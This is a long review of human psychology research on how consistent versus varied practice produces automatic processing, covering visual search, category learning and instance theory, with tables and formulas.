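The more often a letter had been a distractor, the less people improved at finding it. Accuracy levelled off at about 52% on the 9:61 letters after some 19 blocks and at about 57% on the 10:20 letter after 37 blocks, but this difference in accuracy was not significant. People were still improving on the other three letters when the experiment ended. Their improvement on the 10:10 letter was about halfway between that on the 10:0 and 9:61 letters.

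The statistics support this overall trend better than they support the individual steps. Significant differences appeared only between letters two or more steps apart, not between 10:0 and 10:5, 10:5 and 10:10, or 10:10 and 10:20. Accuracy changed significantly from one test to the next only for the 10:0 letter. Schneider and Fisk first describe the 10:10 condition as improving at about half the full rate, but later as improving little, if at all. The exact shape of the curve is uncertain because the experiment had nine people, each with one letter per condition.

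Schneider and Fisk also suggest that practice and consistency multiply. In symbols,

$$\text{improvement} \approx k \times \text{practice} \times \text{consistency}$$

where $k$ is a constant and consistency is close to zero for the 10:20 letter. Hundreds of trials with a 9:61 letter achieved little because one factor was tiny, and consistency made no clear difference until the fourth of the six tests because the other factor was still small. The data support an interaction of this general kind, but Schneider and Fisk did not fit the formula or compare it with alternatives.

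### The same letters in a second task

The same nine people then did a dual-task experiment. The letters from the 10:0 to 10:20 conditions now appeared only as targets, while the 9:61 letters remained varied. In the dual-task trials, people looked for one VM letter, but any of the four other letters might appear in its place. The experimenters told them to protect their VM performance and gave feedback only on that.

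In the first five blocks, people detected the former 10:20 letter 5% of the time, close to chance, and the 10:10 letter 12% of the time. Over all 40 blocks, they detected the 10:0 letter about 30 percentage points more often than the 10:20 letter. During training, they had searched for both letters equally often and had found the 10:20 letter about 82% as many times as the 10:0 letter, so a lack of successful practice cannot easily explain the gap.

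People also seem to have followed the instruction to protect the VM search. Their VM detection fell by 25 points when they had to look for two VM letters, but by only 5 points in the dual task, which was not significant. If they had diverted much attention to the consistent letters, it should have fallen further in the dual task.

When people looked for each letter alone, the effect of earlier consistency was only half as large, at 15 points. Schneider and Fisk assume that automatic and controlled processes run side by side and that a person detects a target when either one finds it. If the two succeed independently, with probabilities $P_a$ and $P_c$, the chance of detection is

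$$P = 1 - (1 - P_a)(1 - P_c)$$

In the dual task, people have hardly any attention left for the consistent letters, so $P_c$ is near zero and the full difference in $P_a$ is visible. When a person looks for one letter alone, controlled search catches many of the targets that the automatic process misses. If it catches about half, as it did for the 9:61 letters in training, a gap of 30 points shrinks to 15. The match is partly luck, because the displays in the second experiment had three letters instead of four. But the calculation shows why a person can seem reasonably skilled until a second task takes their attention.

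Dual-task performance on the consistent letters rose by 39 points over the 40 blocks. Schneider and Fisk attribute most of this gain to people learning to combine the two searches, because the 10:0 letter had already been the target on 840 trials and was the target on only 160 more in the dual task. The former 10:10 and 10:20 letters may also have benefited from being consistent for the first time.

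### How to count the exceptions

The label 10:20 hides a difficulty that Schneider and Fisk point out themselves. A target appeared in one frame of its trial, but a distractor appeared in nearly all 12, or 11.75 on average. A letter that was a distractor on 20 trials was therefore on the screen as a distractor about 235 times, so 10:235 might be a better label. The choice makes a large difference to how consistent each condition looks:

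| Condition | Target share, counting trials | Distractor appearances per block | Target share, counting appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 10:5 | 67% | 59 | 15% |
| 10:10 | 50% | 118 | 8% |
| 10:20 | 33% | 235 | 4% |
| 9:61 | 13% | 717 | 1% |

If we count trials, people stopped improving when a letter was a target a third of the time, but if we count appearances, they still improved on a letter that was a target only 15% of the time. Schneider and Fisk think improvement depends on how often a person detects the item as a target compared with how often they actively examine and reject it, rather than on either count. Nobody can examine every letter at 110 ms per frame, so the effective ratio of detections to rejections for the letter that showed no gain is probably between 10:20 and 10:235. The ratio will also change with the task and the display, so Schneider and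 Fisk warn against applying their figures elsewhere.

Even so, people seem to tolerate some exceptions. The 10:5 letter was an exception on a third of its trials, and people still learned to detect it almost as well as the 10:0 letter. This result is less strict than the advice at the end of Schneider and Fisk's paper, where William James, writing in 1890, says to allow no exception until a new habit is secure. But the tolerance seems to have a limit, and Schneider and Fisk cite a similar one from experiments on concept learning, where people learned effectively nothing once more than 30% of the trials gave false feedback.

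### Inconsistency before and after training

Fisk and colleagues later tested how inconsistency affects a skill people already have. On each trial, 32 students read the name of a category, such as "vehicles", and then indicated which of three words belonged to it. They first completed 3,000 consistent trials with each of two target categories. For the next four sessions, one category stayed consistent for everyone. The other stayed consistent for one group of eight students, but for the other groups it was the target on 67%, 50% or 33% of the trials in which it appeared. Finally, everyone returned to consistent practice.

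The introduction of exceptions slowed people down immediately:

| Consistency of the changed category | End of training | First session with the new mapping | Slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 502 ms | 592 ms | 90 ms |
| 67% | 504 ms | 671 ms | 167 ms |
| 50% | 508 ms | 654 ms | 146 ms |
| 33% | 500 ms | 724 ms | 224 ms |

New distractors alone slowed responses by about 90 ms (top row). Responses to the category that stayed consistent slowed by a similar amount in every group, so holding back one habit did not noticeably disturb the other.

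Fisk and colleagues doubt that people had unlearned the skill so soon, because a few hundred exceptions are few compared with 3,000 consistent trials. They suggest instead that people stopped trusting their automatic responses and began to check them with slower, controlled processing. The results after the return to full consistency support this explanation. In the first session, even the 33% group responded to the old category in 567 ms, compared with 622 ms for a category that was new to the task. Some damage remained, though, since seven of the eight people in that group had lost more speed on the changed category than on the one that had stayed consistent, compared with two of the eight in the 100% group.

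In another experiment, Fisk and colleagues included the exceptions from the start. Seventeen people practised for six sessions with one category that was always consistent and another that was 100%, 67% or 33% consistent, depending on their group. By the end, the groups responded to the second category in 602, 635 and 698 ms respectively, so less consistency again meant slower responses. The 33% group had still become 137 ms faster since its first session, and people had also become 107 to 170 ms faster in the VM condition.

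When all the mappings then became consistent and the distractors changed, the differences almost vanished. The three groups responded to the second category in 583, 588 and 586 ms. Responses to a category that had been a distractor twice as often as a target were now about as fast as responses to one that had never been a distractor.

This seems to conflict with the 10:20 letter, which had the same ratio of target to distractor trials and showed little or no improvement. One possible explanation comes from a proposal by Schneider and Detweiler, which Fisk and colleagues cite, that a target gains strength up to four times as fast as a distractor loses it. Let $t$ be the number of target trials, $d$ the number of distractor trials, and $r$ the number of times a person examines and rejects the item on each distractor trial. The net gain is then

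$$G = t - \frac{r\,d}{4}$$

In the category task, each word appears only once per trial, so $r$ is at most about 1. With 200 target trials and 400 distractor trials per session, the gain is $200 - 100 = 100$, half of what full consistency would give. In the letter task, a distractor can appear repeatedly within a trial, so $r$ can be higher. If people rejected each distractor letter about twice per trial, the gains for 10:0, 10:5, 10:10 and 10:20 would be 10, 7.5, 5 and 0. This matches the pattern Schneider and Fisk reported, including the halfway position of the 10:10 letter. If people had rejected the letter every time it appeared, the 10:5 letter would have had a negative gain, but it clearly improved. However, nobody measured $r$, and choosing its value to fit the data guarantees some agreement. The calculation shows only that the two experiments need not contradict each other.

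Another possible explanation is that people learned to search better. Donald Fisher's theory holds that people learn which features best separate particular targets from particular distractors, and in what order to check them. They can do this under VM too, although there are usually more combinations to learn. Fisk and colleagues accept that such strategies exist but doubt that they explain these results. If they did, people with more VM practice should have become faster at VM search. The group with 3,600 VM trials ended at 692 ms, the group with 3,000 at 652 ms, and the group with 1,200 at 715 ms, so the group with the most practice was not the fastest. Each group had only five or six members, however, so this is weak evidence against Fisher's explanation.

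### Whether automaticity requires consistency

Schneider and Fisk conclude that consistency is necessary for automatic processing and that its effect is graded. Both can be true if automaticity requires some minimum of consistency and grows stronger above it. Their results show that a mapping does not have to be perfectly consistent for automaticity to develop.

A graded average across people could hide an abrupt change, for example if processing had become fully automatic in some people and not at all in others. Schneider and Fisk report that the curves for individual people were graded too, which makes this less likely. But each person's score is also an average over many trials, so a process that either works completely or fails on each trial would still produce a smooth curve if it worked more often for more consistent letters.

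The evidence that automaticity requires consistency comes from failures. Logan's participants did not eliminate the interference between their two tasks while the keys varied, Schneider and Fisk's could not combine two VM searches, and people could hardly detect the 10:20 letter when their attention was elsewhere. All three failures concern one mark of automaticity, the ability to do something with little or no attention. They cannot prove that no amount of varied practice would ever be enough, but they all suggest that consistency is necessary.

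Other marks of automaticity may need much less consistency. *Controlled information processing, automaticity, and the burden of proof* (Anderson, 2017) describes an experiment in which people saw a colored cue and then a row of letters. They had to respond to the middle letter only if its color matched the cue, which changed unpredictably from trial to trial. The letters on either side were irrelevant. When these side letters were in the cued color, people responded faster if the side letters called for the same response as the middle letter. When the side letters were in the other color, people responded more slowly if the side letters called for the same response, as though the color had made people hold that response back.

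So each color meant "respond" on some trials and "don't respond" on others, which is a varied mapping, yet the colors still influenced how people processed letters they were supposed to ignore. Anderson concludes that people can deliberately prepare for a task and then carry out parts of it involuntarily. Other studies in the same review suggest that involuntary processing can develop within a single session, for example when a stimulus has signalled a reward.

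This is a serious objection if "automatic" means involuntary. Anderson deliberately adopts that definition and sets aside the older requirement that an automatic process should not need limited mental resources. The color experiment does not show that people could do the task while giving their attention to something else. Apparently, an instruction can immediately make a response hard to withhold, whereas in the dual-task experiments only consistent practice made a search undemanding enough to run alongside another.

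These percentages also depend on what the experimenter counts as the same item. Schneider and Fisk measured the consistency of individual letter shapes, but they say in a note that they have not defined what the consistent feature has to be. They suggest that people might learn to detect any color that differs from the background, even if each color is sometimes a target and sometimes a distractor. The mapping of individual colors would then be varied, but the difference between target and background would be perfectly consistent.

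## What has to stay the same: the item, the category, the rule or the context

As Schneider and Fisk's color example shows, whether a mapping counts as consistent depends on how we describe the task.

Write $x$ for everything a person has to go on in a trial, including the display, the memory set, the instructions and the surroundings. A description $\varphi$ keeps part of this and drops the rest. The mapping is consistent under $\varphi$ if one fixed function $g$ gives the correct response on every trial:

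$$\text{correct response} = g(\varphi(x))$$

In a varied-mapping search, the letter D changes roles between trials, so no such function exists if $\varphi$ keeps only the letter's identity. If $\varphi$ keeps both the letter and the memory set, the function exists and is "respond if the letter is in the memory set". The 1977 definition uses the individual character as its description, which suits a search for letters and digits. To find out whether people can learn from other kinds of consistency, researchers need tasks in which individual items change roles while something else stays the same.

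### Combinations of features

Even a single letter can be described by its color, its shape or the combination of the two. Schneider (1982), in *Automatic/Control Processing Concepts and Their Implications for the Training of Skill*, summarizes a research project for the US Office of Naval Research in which people searched for such combinations. If the target is a green X among green Ts and blue Xs, for instance, neither color nor shape alone identifies it. With practice, the extra time for each character on display fell from 26 to 10 ms. In a related task, people looked for a row with green Xs and blue Ts on one side and blue Xs and green Ts on the other. Both sides contain both colors and both shapes, so only the combinations differ. Over about 900 trials, people's time fell from more than 2 seconds to 0.76 seconds.

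Schneider does not call this search automatic. Response times still rose linearly with the number of comparisons, and they rose twice as steeply when the target was absent, as they do in a serial search that stops at the first match. People can clearly benefit from a consistent combination of inconsistent features, but they may just have become faster at controlled search.

In other experiments from the same project, people watched a line segment make three movements and had to recognize particular sequences. They recognized a sequence better if it had always been a target than if it had changed roles. This advantage disappeared when the experimenters rotated the patterns. Rotation preserves the turns and their order, so people had apparently learned the movements as they appeared on the screen rather than the more abstract sequence of turns.

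### Categories and their members

*Automatic Information Processing and High-Performance Skills* (Eggemeier, Bower and colleagues, 1991) reviews a category search experiment by Hale and Eggemeier. People decided whether a word such as "potato" belonged to any of the categories they held in memory, such as vegetables. Those who practised under consistent mapping responded faster than those under varied mapping, and the number of categories affected them less. But in the consistent condition both the words and the categories kept their roles, so people could have learned either.

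Schneider speculates that whether people learn to respond to individual words or to their category depends on how often each word recurs. If a person sees the same few words repeatedly, each word would acquire its own automatic response, whereas with a large set of words from a category, the person would learn to respond to the category. A habit tied to particular words would not help with a word that is new to the task. Schneider reports that training people to respond to classes of events helps them generalize.

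*Automatic Information Processing and High-Performance Skills* (Fisk, Rogers and colleagues, 1991), a separate report for the US Air Force with the same main title, describes an experiment that compared the effects of consistency in individual words and in whole categories. Each category had eight words. In one category, all eight were always targets. In the others, only six, four or two were always targets, and the remaining words were targets on some trials and distractors on others. After 12 days of practice, how well people detected a word depended on that word's own consistency, even when the rest of its category was inconsistent. Two further days of transfer tests showed that the inconsistent words did limit what people learned about the category as a whole.

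People therefore seem to learn about both the word and the category. An exception can weaken the response to a category without disrupting the habits for the other words in it. Learning can also spread between items. In another experiment in the same report, when people could quickly combine the targets into one larger set, detecting one target seemed to strengthen their response to all of them.

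### The largest digit in a display

Relations between items are a harder test, because they can stay the same while every item changes roles. In *Is Consistent Mapping Necessary for High-Speed Search?*, Durso, Cooke and colleagues (1987) asked people to report the largest digit in a display. Most digits changed roles from trial to trial, as in the digit task from the nine-year retention study. Practice still significantly reduced the time people took for each extra digit, which should not have happened if they needed each digit to keep its role.

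One possible explanation is that people learned which digits were likely to be the answer. Suppose a display contains four different digits drawn at random from 1 to 9. A digit $d$ in the display is the largest if the other three are all smaller, which has the probability

$$P(d \text{ is largest}) = \binom{d-1}{3} \Big/ \binom{8}{3}$$

This comes to 62.5% for an 8, 18% for a 6 and 2% for a 4. Someone who learned to favor high digits would then benefit from partial consistency, like the people who practised with Schneider and Fisk's 10:5 letter. But Durso and colleagues found that these probabilities could not account for the improvement. They concluded that people can speed up their search without a perfectly consistent mapping from stimulus to response.

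Defenders of the consistency condition can reply that the task was consistent at a higher level, because the same rule always determined the answer from the display. Eggemeier and colleagues cite two later sets of experiments, by Fisk, Oransky and Skedsvold and by Kramer, Strayer and Buckley, as evidence that people can develop automatic processing from a consistent rule. The equal savings that Cooke and colleagues found after nine years also fit this view.

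The result is therefore evidence against requiring individual items to be mapped consistently, but not against every consistency requirement. It is also weaker evidence about automaticity than about speed, because adults have compared digits since childhood and laboratory practice may only have made those comparisons faster.

But a constant rule does not always lead to such gains. In Kristofferson's experiments, a month of varied-mapping practice hardly changed the slope, even though "respond to anything in the memory set" is as constant a rule as "report the largest digit". Applying the digit rule requires knowing the order of the digits, which is permanent knowledge, whereas applying the memory-set rule requires remembering a set that is new on every trial.

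Eggemeier and colleagues discuss a case between a fixed item and a general relation. Operators of some Air Force systems watch for acronyms that stand for system parameters, each with a number beside it, and respond when a number is out of tolerance. The same number may be acceptable for one parameter and out of tolerance for another, so only the pair of acronym and number has a fixed meaning. People already know that a potato is a vegetable, but they don't know these pairs before the task, so they have to learn the rule as well as how to apply it quickly. After ten experiments with spatial patterns and rules of this sort, Eggemeier and colleagues concluded that parts of the theory carry over to such tasks, but that people transfer less of their skill to new complex material than one might hope.

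### Consistent parts of an inconsistent task

Detecting a target requires a person to notice it and respond to it, and sometimes only one of these steps is consistent. In one of the Navy experiments, people always attended to the same stimuli, but the required response varied from trial to trial. They learned more slowly than people with a fixed response, but once the response stopped varying, they detected targets as well as the fixed-response group. Schneider concludes that people can automate the consistent parts of a task even if the task as a whole is inconsistent.

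In one task, people pressed a sequence of eight buttons. Their pauses and errors decreased with training when the sequence stayed the same, but when it changed from trial to trial, training had almost no effect on their rhythm, and they kept pausing and making errors after every second press. When only one segment varied, people paused and made more errors where that segment began. An inconsistent part need not prevent learning elsewhere, which is one reason trainers may want people to practise the consistent parts separately.

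Almost every task, including varied-mapping search, has some consistent part. We can therefore predict very little from the fact that a task has a consistent component until we specify which component it is and which measure of performance should improve.

### Mappings that hold in one context

A red traffic light has a varied mapping across driving and walking, but a consistent mapping within each. Schneider and colleagues ran 12 experiments on this kind of consistency. They surrounded the letter positions with either Xs in a diamond or Os in a square. A particular letter was always a target when the Xs appeared and always a distractor when the Os did.

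Some people learned to detect these letters as well as letters that were only ever targets. Some needed the Xs and Os at first, but after several hours of practice they could do either task without them, though they then had to remember which task they were doing. Schneider describes a similar experience with two text editors on the same terminal. Without keeping in mind which editor was running, Schneider would type commands that belonged to the other.

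This raises a puzzle about varied mapping, because a memory set is a kind of context too. In both cases the letter and the context together determine the response. The number of contexts might explain why people learn one and not the other. With nine letters and two contexts, there are only 18 combinations to learn. With nine letters and memory sets of four, there are

$$\binom{9}{4} = 126$$

possible memory sets and $9 \times 126 = 1134$ combinations, so a person meets each one only rarely.

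The number of contexts cannot be the whole explanation, though. In Shiffrin and Schneider's categorical condition, a person had only 16 combinations of letter and target group to learn, but the search was still controlled after 24 sessions. Perhaps the Xs and Os helped because they were on the screen with the letters, whereas people had to remember the memory set. Differences between people may also matter, since only some of Schneider's participants succeeded.

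Context can also mean the other items in a display. Hong and Kim (2026), in *Implicit learning of social information in contextual cueing*, asked 20 students to find the one woman's face among ten men's faces, all in random positions. In what they call consistent mapping, each woman always appeared with the same five men, some of them shown more than once. In variable mapping, her companions changed from block to block. People took about the same time in both conditions during the first half of the experiment (1.59 and 1.58 seconds), but during the second half they took 1.38 seconds with consistent companions and 1.45 seconds with changing ones. Nobody reported noticing the pairings, and when asked to guess which woman belonged with a group of men, people did no better than chance.

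Both conditions are consistent by the 1977 definition, because women's faces were always targets and men's faces were always distractors. Hong and Kim varied only whether a target appeared with the same distractors each time. Keeping the distractors the same may therefore add a small gain to that from a consistent response, but the evidence is weak. Hong and Kim had not planned to compare the two halves, they found no support for an effect of mapping when they analyzed all eight stages, and several earlier studies had failed to find reliable learning from the identity of the distractors alone.

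### Practising a rule and practising a response

If someone sorts objects by a rule thousands of times, the rule might become automatic, or the person might learn a separate response to each object. Roeder and Ashby (2016), in *What is Automatized during Perceptual Categorization?*, tried to find out which happens. They showed people discs with stripes that varied in width and angle. People pressed one of two keys to assign each disc to category A or B, and 27 of them completed 12,300 trials each.

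Seventeen people practised sorting striped discs into two categories, A and B, by a simple rule. On most days, discs with very wide or very narrow stripes belonged to A and the rest to B. On every third day, the category depended on the angle of the stripes instead, and half of the discs switched category. If people had been learning a response to each disc, practice on those days should have made them worse at the discs that switched.

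In the last main session without a second task, people who had practised categories defined by a simple rule were right on 87.1% of the discs that kept their category and 88.0% of those that switched, a difference well within chance. The other ten people practised categories that depend on width and angle together, in a way that no simple verbal rule captures. They were right on 89.3% of the discs that kept their category but only 82.1% of those that switched. Roeder and Ashby concluded that people automate the rule when there is one, and otherwise automate links between stimuli and responses.

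Six years later, Ashby and another colleague overturned half of this conclusion. Kovacs and Ashby (2022), in *On what it means to automatize a rule*, noticed that the third-day rule had concerned a different feature of the discs. If people ignored the angle on the main days and the width on the third days, they were in effect seeing different stimuli, and nothing had switched. So Kovacs and Ashby repeated the experiment with 31 new people and made width the relevant feature every day. Dividing the range of widths into four bands gives these categories:

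| Stripe width | Main days | Third days | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widest | A | A | stays the same |
| Fairly wide | B | A | switches |
| Fairly narrow | B | B | stays the same |
| Narrowest | A | B | switches |

This time, people were slower and less accurate in every session on the discs that switched. The main-day and third-day rules differed in both experiments, so if people had automated a rule, both experiments should have produced the same result. Kovacs and Ashby conclude that people had instead linked a range of values on the feature they were attending to with a key press.

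Another possible explanation is that people sometimes applied the wrong day's rule by mistake. This would produce errors only on discs that switch, and in about a third of the third-day sessions a few responses did fit the main-day rule. But such mistakes would have had the same effect in the 2016 experiment, where the main days showed no difference. The explanation therefore requires that people confuse two rules about width more easily than a rule about width and a rule about angle, which is plausible and which the experiment does not rule out.

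Kovacs and Ashby's other experiment also supports their reading. They trained 29 people for 8,400 trials to sort discs by whether the stripes were shallow or steep, then introduced new discs that followed the same rule. For 15 people, the new discs had unfamiliar widths but familiar angles. For the other 14, the angles were unfamiliar and further from the category boundary, which should have made the discs easier to sort.

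Everyone sorted the new discs accurately. Having to remember the sizes and values of two digits at the same time slowed the people who saw new angles by more than 100 ms, but did not significantly slow those who saw new widths. The interference lasted for all 200 trials, too long for surprise at the new discs to explain it.

Automatic processing thus transferred to new discs, as long as the relevant feature had a familiar value. When that value was new, people could still follow the rule, but doing so took attention again. They had automated more than their responses to particular discs, but less than the whole verbal rule.

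The skill also includes the link to the response key. Helie, Waldschmidt and Ashby (2010), in *Automaticity in rule-based and information-integration categorization*, had people practise for more than 10,000 trials and then swapped the positions of the keys. Roeder and Ashby report that the swap interfered about equally whether or not the categories followed a simple rule, and that people hardly recovered over the next 600 trials. Early in training, swapping the keys disturbs people much less if they are following a rule, so the habit of pressing a particular key develops with practice.

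In Kovacs and Ashby's experiment, the swap also impaired people sorting discs with unfamiliar angles. They had gone back to working out the category in a controlled way, but the step from category to key was still automatic. One skill can therefore contain several mappings, and a change that breaks one can leave another in place.

### Whether every solvable task is consistent

The more kinds of consistency researchers accept, the easier it becomes to find one in any task that people have automated. This leads to an objection that threatens to make the whole condition empty:

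1. A task is solvable only if the information a person has on each trial determines the correct response.
2. In that case, a fixed function leads from the information to the response. We can simply choose the description that keeps everything, $\varphi(x) = x$.
3. Every solvable task is therefore consistent under at least one description, and this includes varied-mapping search.
4. People do not automate varied-mapping search, so consistency under some description is not enough. The task must be consistent under a description that the learner can use.
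5. If researchers decide which descriptions a learner can use by looking at what became automatic, no result can count against the condition. When people succeed, they had a usable description, and when they fail, they had none.

The condition then has content only if researchers can specify the usable descriptions from other evidence. The first three steps are hard to dispute, and the experiments illustrate them:

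| Task | What changes roles | What determines the response | Effect of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied-mapping search | each letter | letter and memory set | slope hardly changes |
| Largest digit | most digits | order of the digits shown | slope falls |
| Color and shape | each color and shape | their combination | slope falls from 26 to 10 ms |
| Xs or Os around the display | each letter | letter and surrounding symbols | some people become automatic |

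Something stays constant in every row, including the one where practice fails, so finding a constant can't explain why practice fails there and works in the others. The higher-order reply to Durso and colleagues is incomplete for the same reason. It identifies something constant in the largest-digit task, but it gives no basis for predicting that people can use that relation and not membership in the memory set.

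The best reply is to reject the circular procedure in step 5 and measure which descriptions people use before asking what they automate. Kovacs and Ashby come close to this. Their model of the brain pathways had left open whether people respond to the whole disc or only to its relevant feature. The experiment with new discs favored the relevant feature, which let them predict that switching categories would cause interference if width mattered every day. That prediction could have failed, and it should have failed if the older view that people automate rules were correct.

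They also had evidence from the speed of early learning. People learn categories that depend on a single feature faster than the same categories rotated so that both features matter, but pigeons and rats learn the two kinds equally fast. This suggests that people can pick out one feature and ignore the other, and experimenters can show this long before anything becomes automatic.

Experimenters can also influence which description people use. In work reviewed in *Using the theory of constructed emotion to inform the study of cognition-emotion interactions*, Dreisbach and colleagues gave people the same eight words and two keys but different instructions. Some people learned the key for each word separately. Others learned a single rule, for example one key for things that move and the other for things that don't. A third group learned two rules, and the color of the word showed which one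 to apply. The correct responses can be identical in all three versions, so you can't tell from the words and keys alone how people are doing the task.

The cost of switching between tasks is one independent sign of how people represent what they are doing. In *Exploring the Limitations of the Shielding Function of Categorization Rules in Task-Switching*, people who linked each number to a key, or sorted the numbers into odd and even, showed no such cost. It appeared only after the experimenters introduced cues and people began to treat the trials as two different tasks. A researcher could use a sign like this to establish the representation, and then predict which changes will disrupt people's skill after long practice.

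People may understand an instruction to treat a character as a letter or a digit, though, and still be unable to search for it that way. In 1972, Jonides and Gleitman had people search for the character 0, which was called either "oh" or "zero". They reported that each extra character added about 25 ms to the search when the name put the target in the same category as the other characters. When the name put it in the other category, extra characters added no time, although the shape was the same. Duncan (1983), in *Category effects in visual search*, tried twice to replicate this effect and failed.

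The reply preserves the condition, but it makes consistency a relation between a task and a learner. Schneider and Shiffrin had defined consistency by the roles of characters, which made it a property of the task alone. If it also depends on the learner, a description that people cannot use might be available to a network that receives the memory set and the display as one input. Some theories already include this relation. According to one account in *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change*, people store each practice trial together with their interpretation of the stimulus and their goal, so a 3 treated as "odd" leaves a different record from a 3 that the same person treats as "small".

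The usable descriptions also change with practice, so a list made on the first day may be out of date by the twentieth. Schneider's participants eventually did without the Xs and Os, and people in the categorical condition learned groups of letters that at first meant nothing to them.

The reply also does not explain why people cannot use membership in the memory set. Having to remember the set and compare it with the display does not fully explain this, even though practice would have to eliminate that controlled work. Finding the largest digit also takes comparison, and people who no longer needed the Xs and Os still had to remember which task they were doing. Explaining these differences requires a theory of what people store during practice and how they use it on later trials.

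## Why consistent practice makes processing automatic

A theory of automaticity has to explain why consistent practice helps so much and why varied practice with the same items helps so little. Psychologists have proposed explanations based on attention, memory and how people group the items. Research on neural networks has added one based on how tasks share internal representations. These explanations differ on what should happen when the items are new, when their roles change, or when a person has a second task.

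### Items that attract attention

Shiffrin and Schneider held that targets gradually acquire the power to attract attention. Schneider turned this idea into a quantitative model in 1985. As Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, summarizes it, the model contains two kinds of learning. Priority learning draws attention to the places in a display that are likely to contain a target, and association learning links a stimulus directly to its response. Each success raises both strengths by a fixed fraction of the distance that remains to the maximum. With $w$ for the current strength and $\lambda$ for the fraction,

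$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \lambda\,(w_{\max} - w)$$

If each success closes a tenth of the remaining gap to the maximum, an item that starts at zero reaches 10% of the maximum after one success, 19% after two and 65% after ten. People therefore improve quickly at first and more slowly later.

In a varied mapping, D gains strength when it is a target and loses it when it is a distractor. The gains and losses cancel, so the person still has to rely on the slow search. Even if they did not cancel completely, D would have little advantage, because every other letter has had the same mix of roles and attracts attention about equally.

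Schneider and Jason Chein developed the approach further in a 2003 computer model called CAP2, which consists of many small networks and a central control system. Early in practice, the control system has to direct messages between the networks. After consistent practice, the networks can prioritize and pass on their messages with little input from the control system.

The attention account explains why people could not ignore their old targets, and why they did worse after targets and distractors were swapped than before any training. It explains less when nothing competes for attention. In Kristofferson's memory searches, people saw only one item at a time, yet consistent practice still reduced the slope, so that improvement would have to come from association learning. The Air Force experiment in which people switched between memory search and visual search supports this division between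 attention and association learning. Practice at visual search prepared people fully for memory search, but not the other way round, as expected if visual search trains both attention and associations while memory search trains only associations.

### Answers retrieved from memory

For tasks that do not involve searching a display, Logan proposed that automatic performance is remembering the answer. People begin with an algorithm, a general but slow procedure. Children, for instance, first add two numbers by counting. Each time, they store an episode, which records the goal, the stimulus, how they interpreted it and how they responded. Attending to a stimulus is enough to store a new episode and to retrieve old ones. On later trials, the algorithm runs at the same time as the retrieval of each stored episode, and whichever finishes first supplies the response. Performance is fully automatic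 when the response comes from memory every time.

The race becomes faster with practice even though no single episode does. Suppose that the time to retrieve one episode varies randomly, following an exponential distribution with an average of 600 ms. The fastest of $N$ episodes then takes $600/N$ ms on average, which is 300 ms for two episodes, 150 ms for four and 75 ms for eight. Each doubling saves less time than the one before. More generally, the response time after $N$ practice trials is

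$$T = a + bN^{-c}$$

where $a$ is the fastest time possible, $b$ is the amount that practice can remove, and $c$ is the rate of learning. Psychologists call this curve the power law of practice and have found it in tasks from rolling cigars to proving theorems. Many theories predict it, but Logan's also predicts that the spread of the response times will shrink with the same exponent $c$. In Logan's experiments on recognizing words and on arithmetic with letters, it did so to a good approximation.

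The race can also explain why slopes flatten. Logan simulated races between memory and algorithms of different speeds. On the first trial, the slowest algorithm took 97 ms longer than the fastest, but after 32 presentations the difference in response time was only 15 ms. If the fastest algorithm were a search through one item and the slowest a search through five, the slope would have fallen from 24 to about 4 ms per item without the search itself getting any faster.

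Logan and Stuart Klapp found this pattern in people who checked equations such as A + 2 = C. At first, people counted through the alphabet and took longer when the number was larger. After 12 sessions with ten letters, the size of the number hardly affected their times. When the experimenters switched to ten other letters, each extra step again added about 400 ms. People had learned the answers to particular problems, rather than how to count much faster. Several people deliberately memorized the hardest problems, those with a 5, and their times on these departed from a smooth curve, falling more steeply after about 24 presentations.

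In this theory, conflicting episodes are useless because the first one retrieved may give the wrong response. Suppose a person has seen D 100 times as a target and 100 times as a distractor. Under this varied mapping, the first episode retrieved is wrong half the time, so the person does better to ignore memory and run the algorithm. If the mapping had been consistent, any of the 200 episodes would have given the right response.

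Logan also considers the possibility that people retrieve only the episodes they stored under the current instructions. Practice would then help a little, because some episodes would still apply. In a varied-mapping search, those would be the episodes with the same memory set, which usually recurs rarely. But in Shiffrin and Schneider's categorical condition, the same two groups of letters kept recurring, and the search remained controlled. People apparently did not use the current group as a retrieval cue, and the theory doesn't explain why.

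### Whether conflicting practice leaves a trace

In Schneider's model, the effects of conflicting practice cancel out, so people should retain little record of it. If people instead store separate episodes, the record should survive even though it does not help them respond. Logan tested this with words, pronounceable nonwords and unpronounceable letter strings. Two groups always answered the same question about each item, either whether it was a word or whether it was pronounceable. Two other groups alternated between the questions. Some items appeared once and others up to 16 times, and afterwards everyone estimated how often they had seen each one.

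Among people who began by judging whether items were words, those who kept the same question gained more speed from repetition than those who alternated between two questions. The difference was largest for pronounceable nonwords, the only items for which the two questions have opposite answers. Those who alternated estimated how often items had appeared just as well, if anything slightly better, so they had remembered the encounters even though they gained less speed from them.

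The result counts against a theory in which practice leaves only a single net strength. A person could still have both a strength that guides the response and separate memories that support the estimates. Logan rejects this combination only because one mechanism is simpler than two. The result was also less clear in the groups that began with pronunciation, where consistency helped only with the pronounceable nonwords and the advantage shrank after 10 or 11 presentations.

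Visual search is harder for instance theory to explain. A display of several letters seldom recurs exactly, so a person can't retrieve an answer to the display as a whole. Logan accepts that people may learn an automatic attention response in such tasks. What happened when targets and distractors were swapped also suggests such a response. If people merely ignored their old episodes after the swap, they should have returned to their first-day performance. Logan describes the result as roughly that, but they did worse than on the first day.

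### Learning a category

Patricia Cheng argued in 1985 that consistent practice may let people switch to an easier task, a change she called restructuring. Someone looking for 7, 4, 8 or 1 among letters can check whether each character is a digit instead of comparing it with four items. The size of the memory set would then stop mattering, even though no comparison had become automatic. Under varied mapping, no lasting category separates the targets from the distractors, so people have to keep comparing.

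Chow's flat search functions give this objection some support, because the search was easy before people could have built up a strong habit. But Cheng's account can't explain on its own why display size made no difference under consistent mapping in 1977, since a person who asks one question about each character has to ask more questions when the display is larger. The account needs a supplement, such as Chow's suggestion that people separate the shapes before attending to any one character.

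Schneider and Shiffrin replied in the same year that categorization and automatization are separate factors. According to Chow, they pointed out that people in the 1977 category experiment did equally well with two sizes of memory set once the roles were fixed. Chow objected that it was unclear why this indicated automatic processing. The objection is fair, since the size of the memory set would also not affect someone who relies on a category.

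The swap experiments are a better answer to Cheng. If people had only learned to tell two sets apart, they should have adapted almost at once when the sets exchanged roles. One could reply that people had learned only the target set as a category, so they had to learn a new category after the swap. But this would explain why performance returned to its starting level, not why it fell below it.

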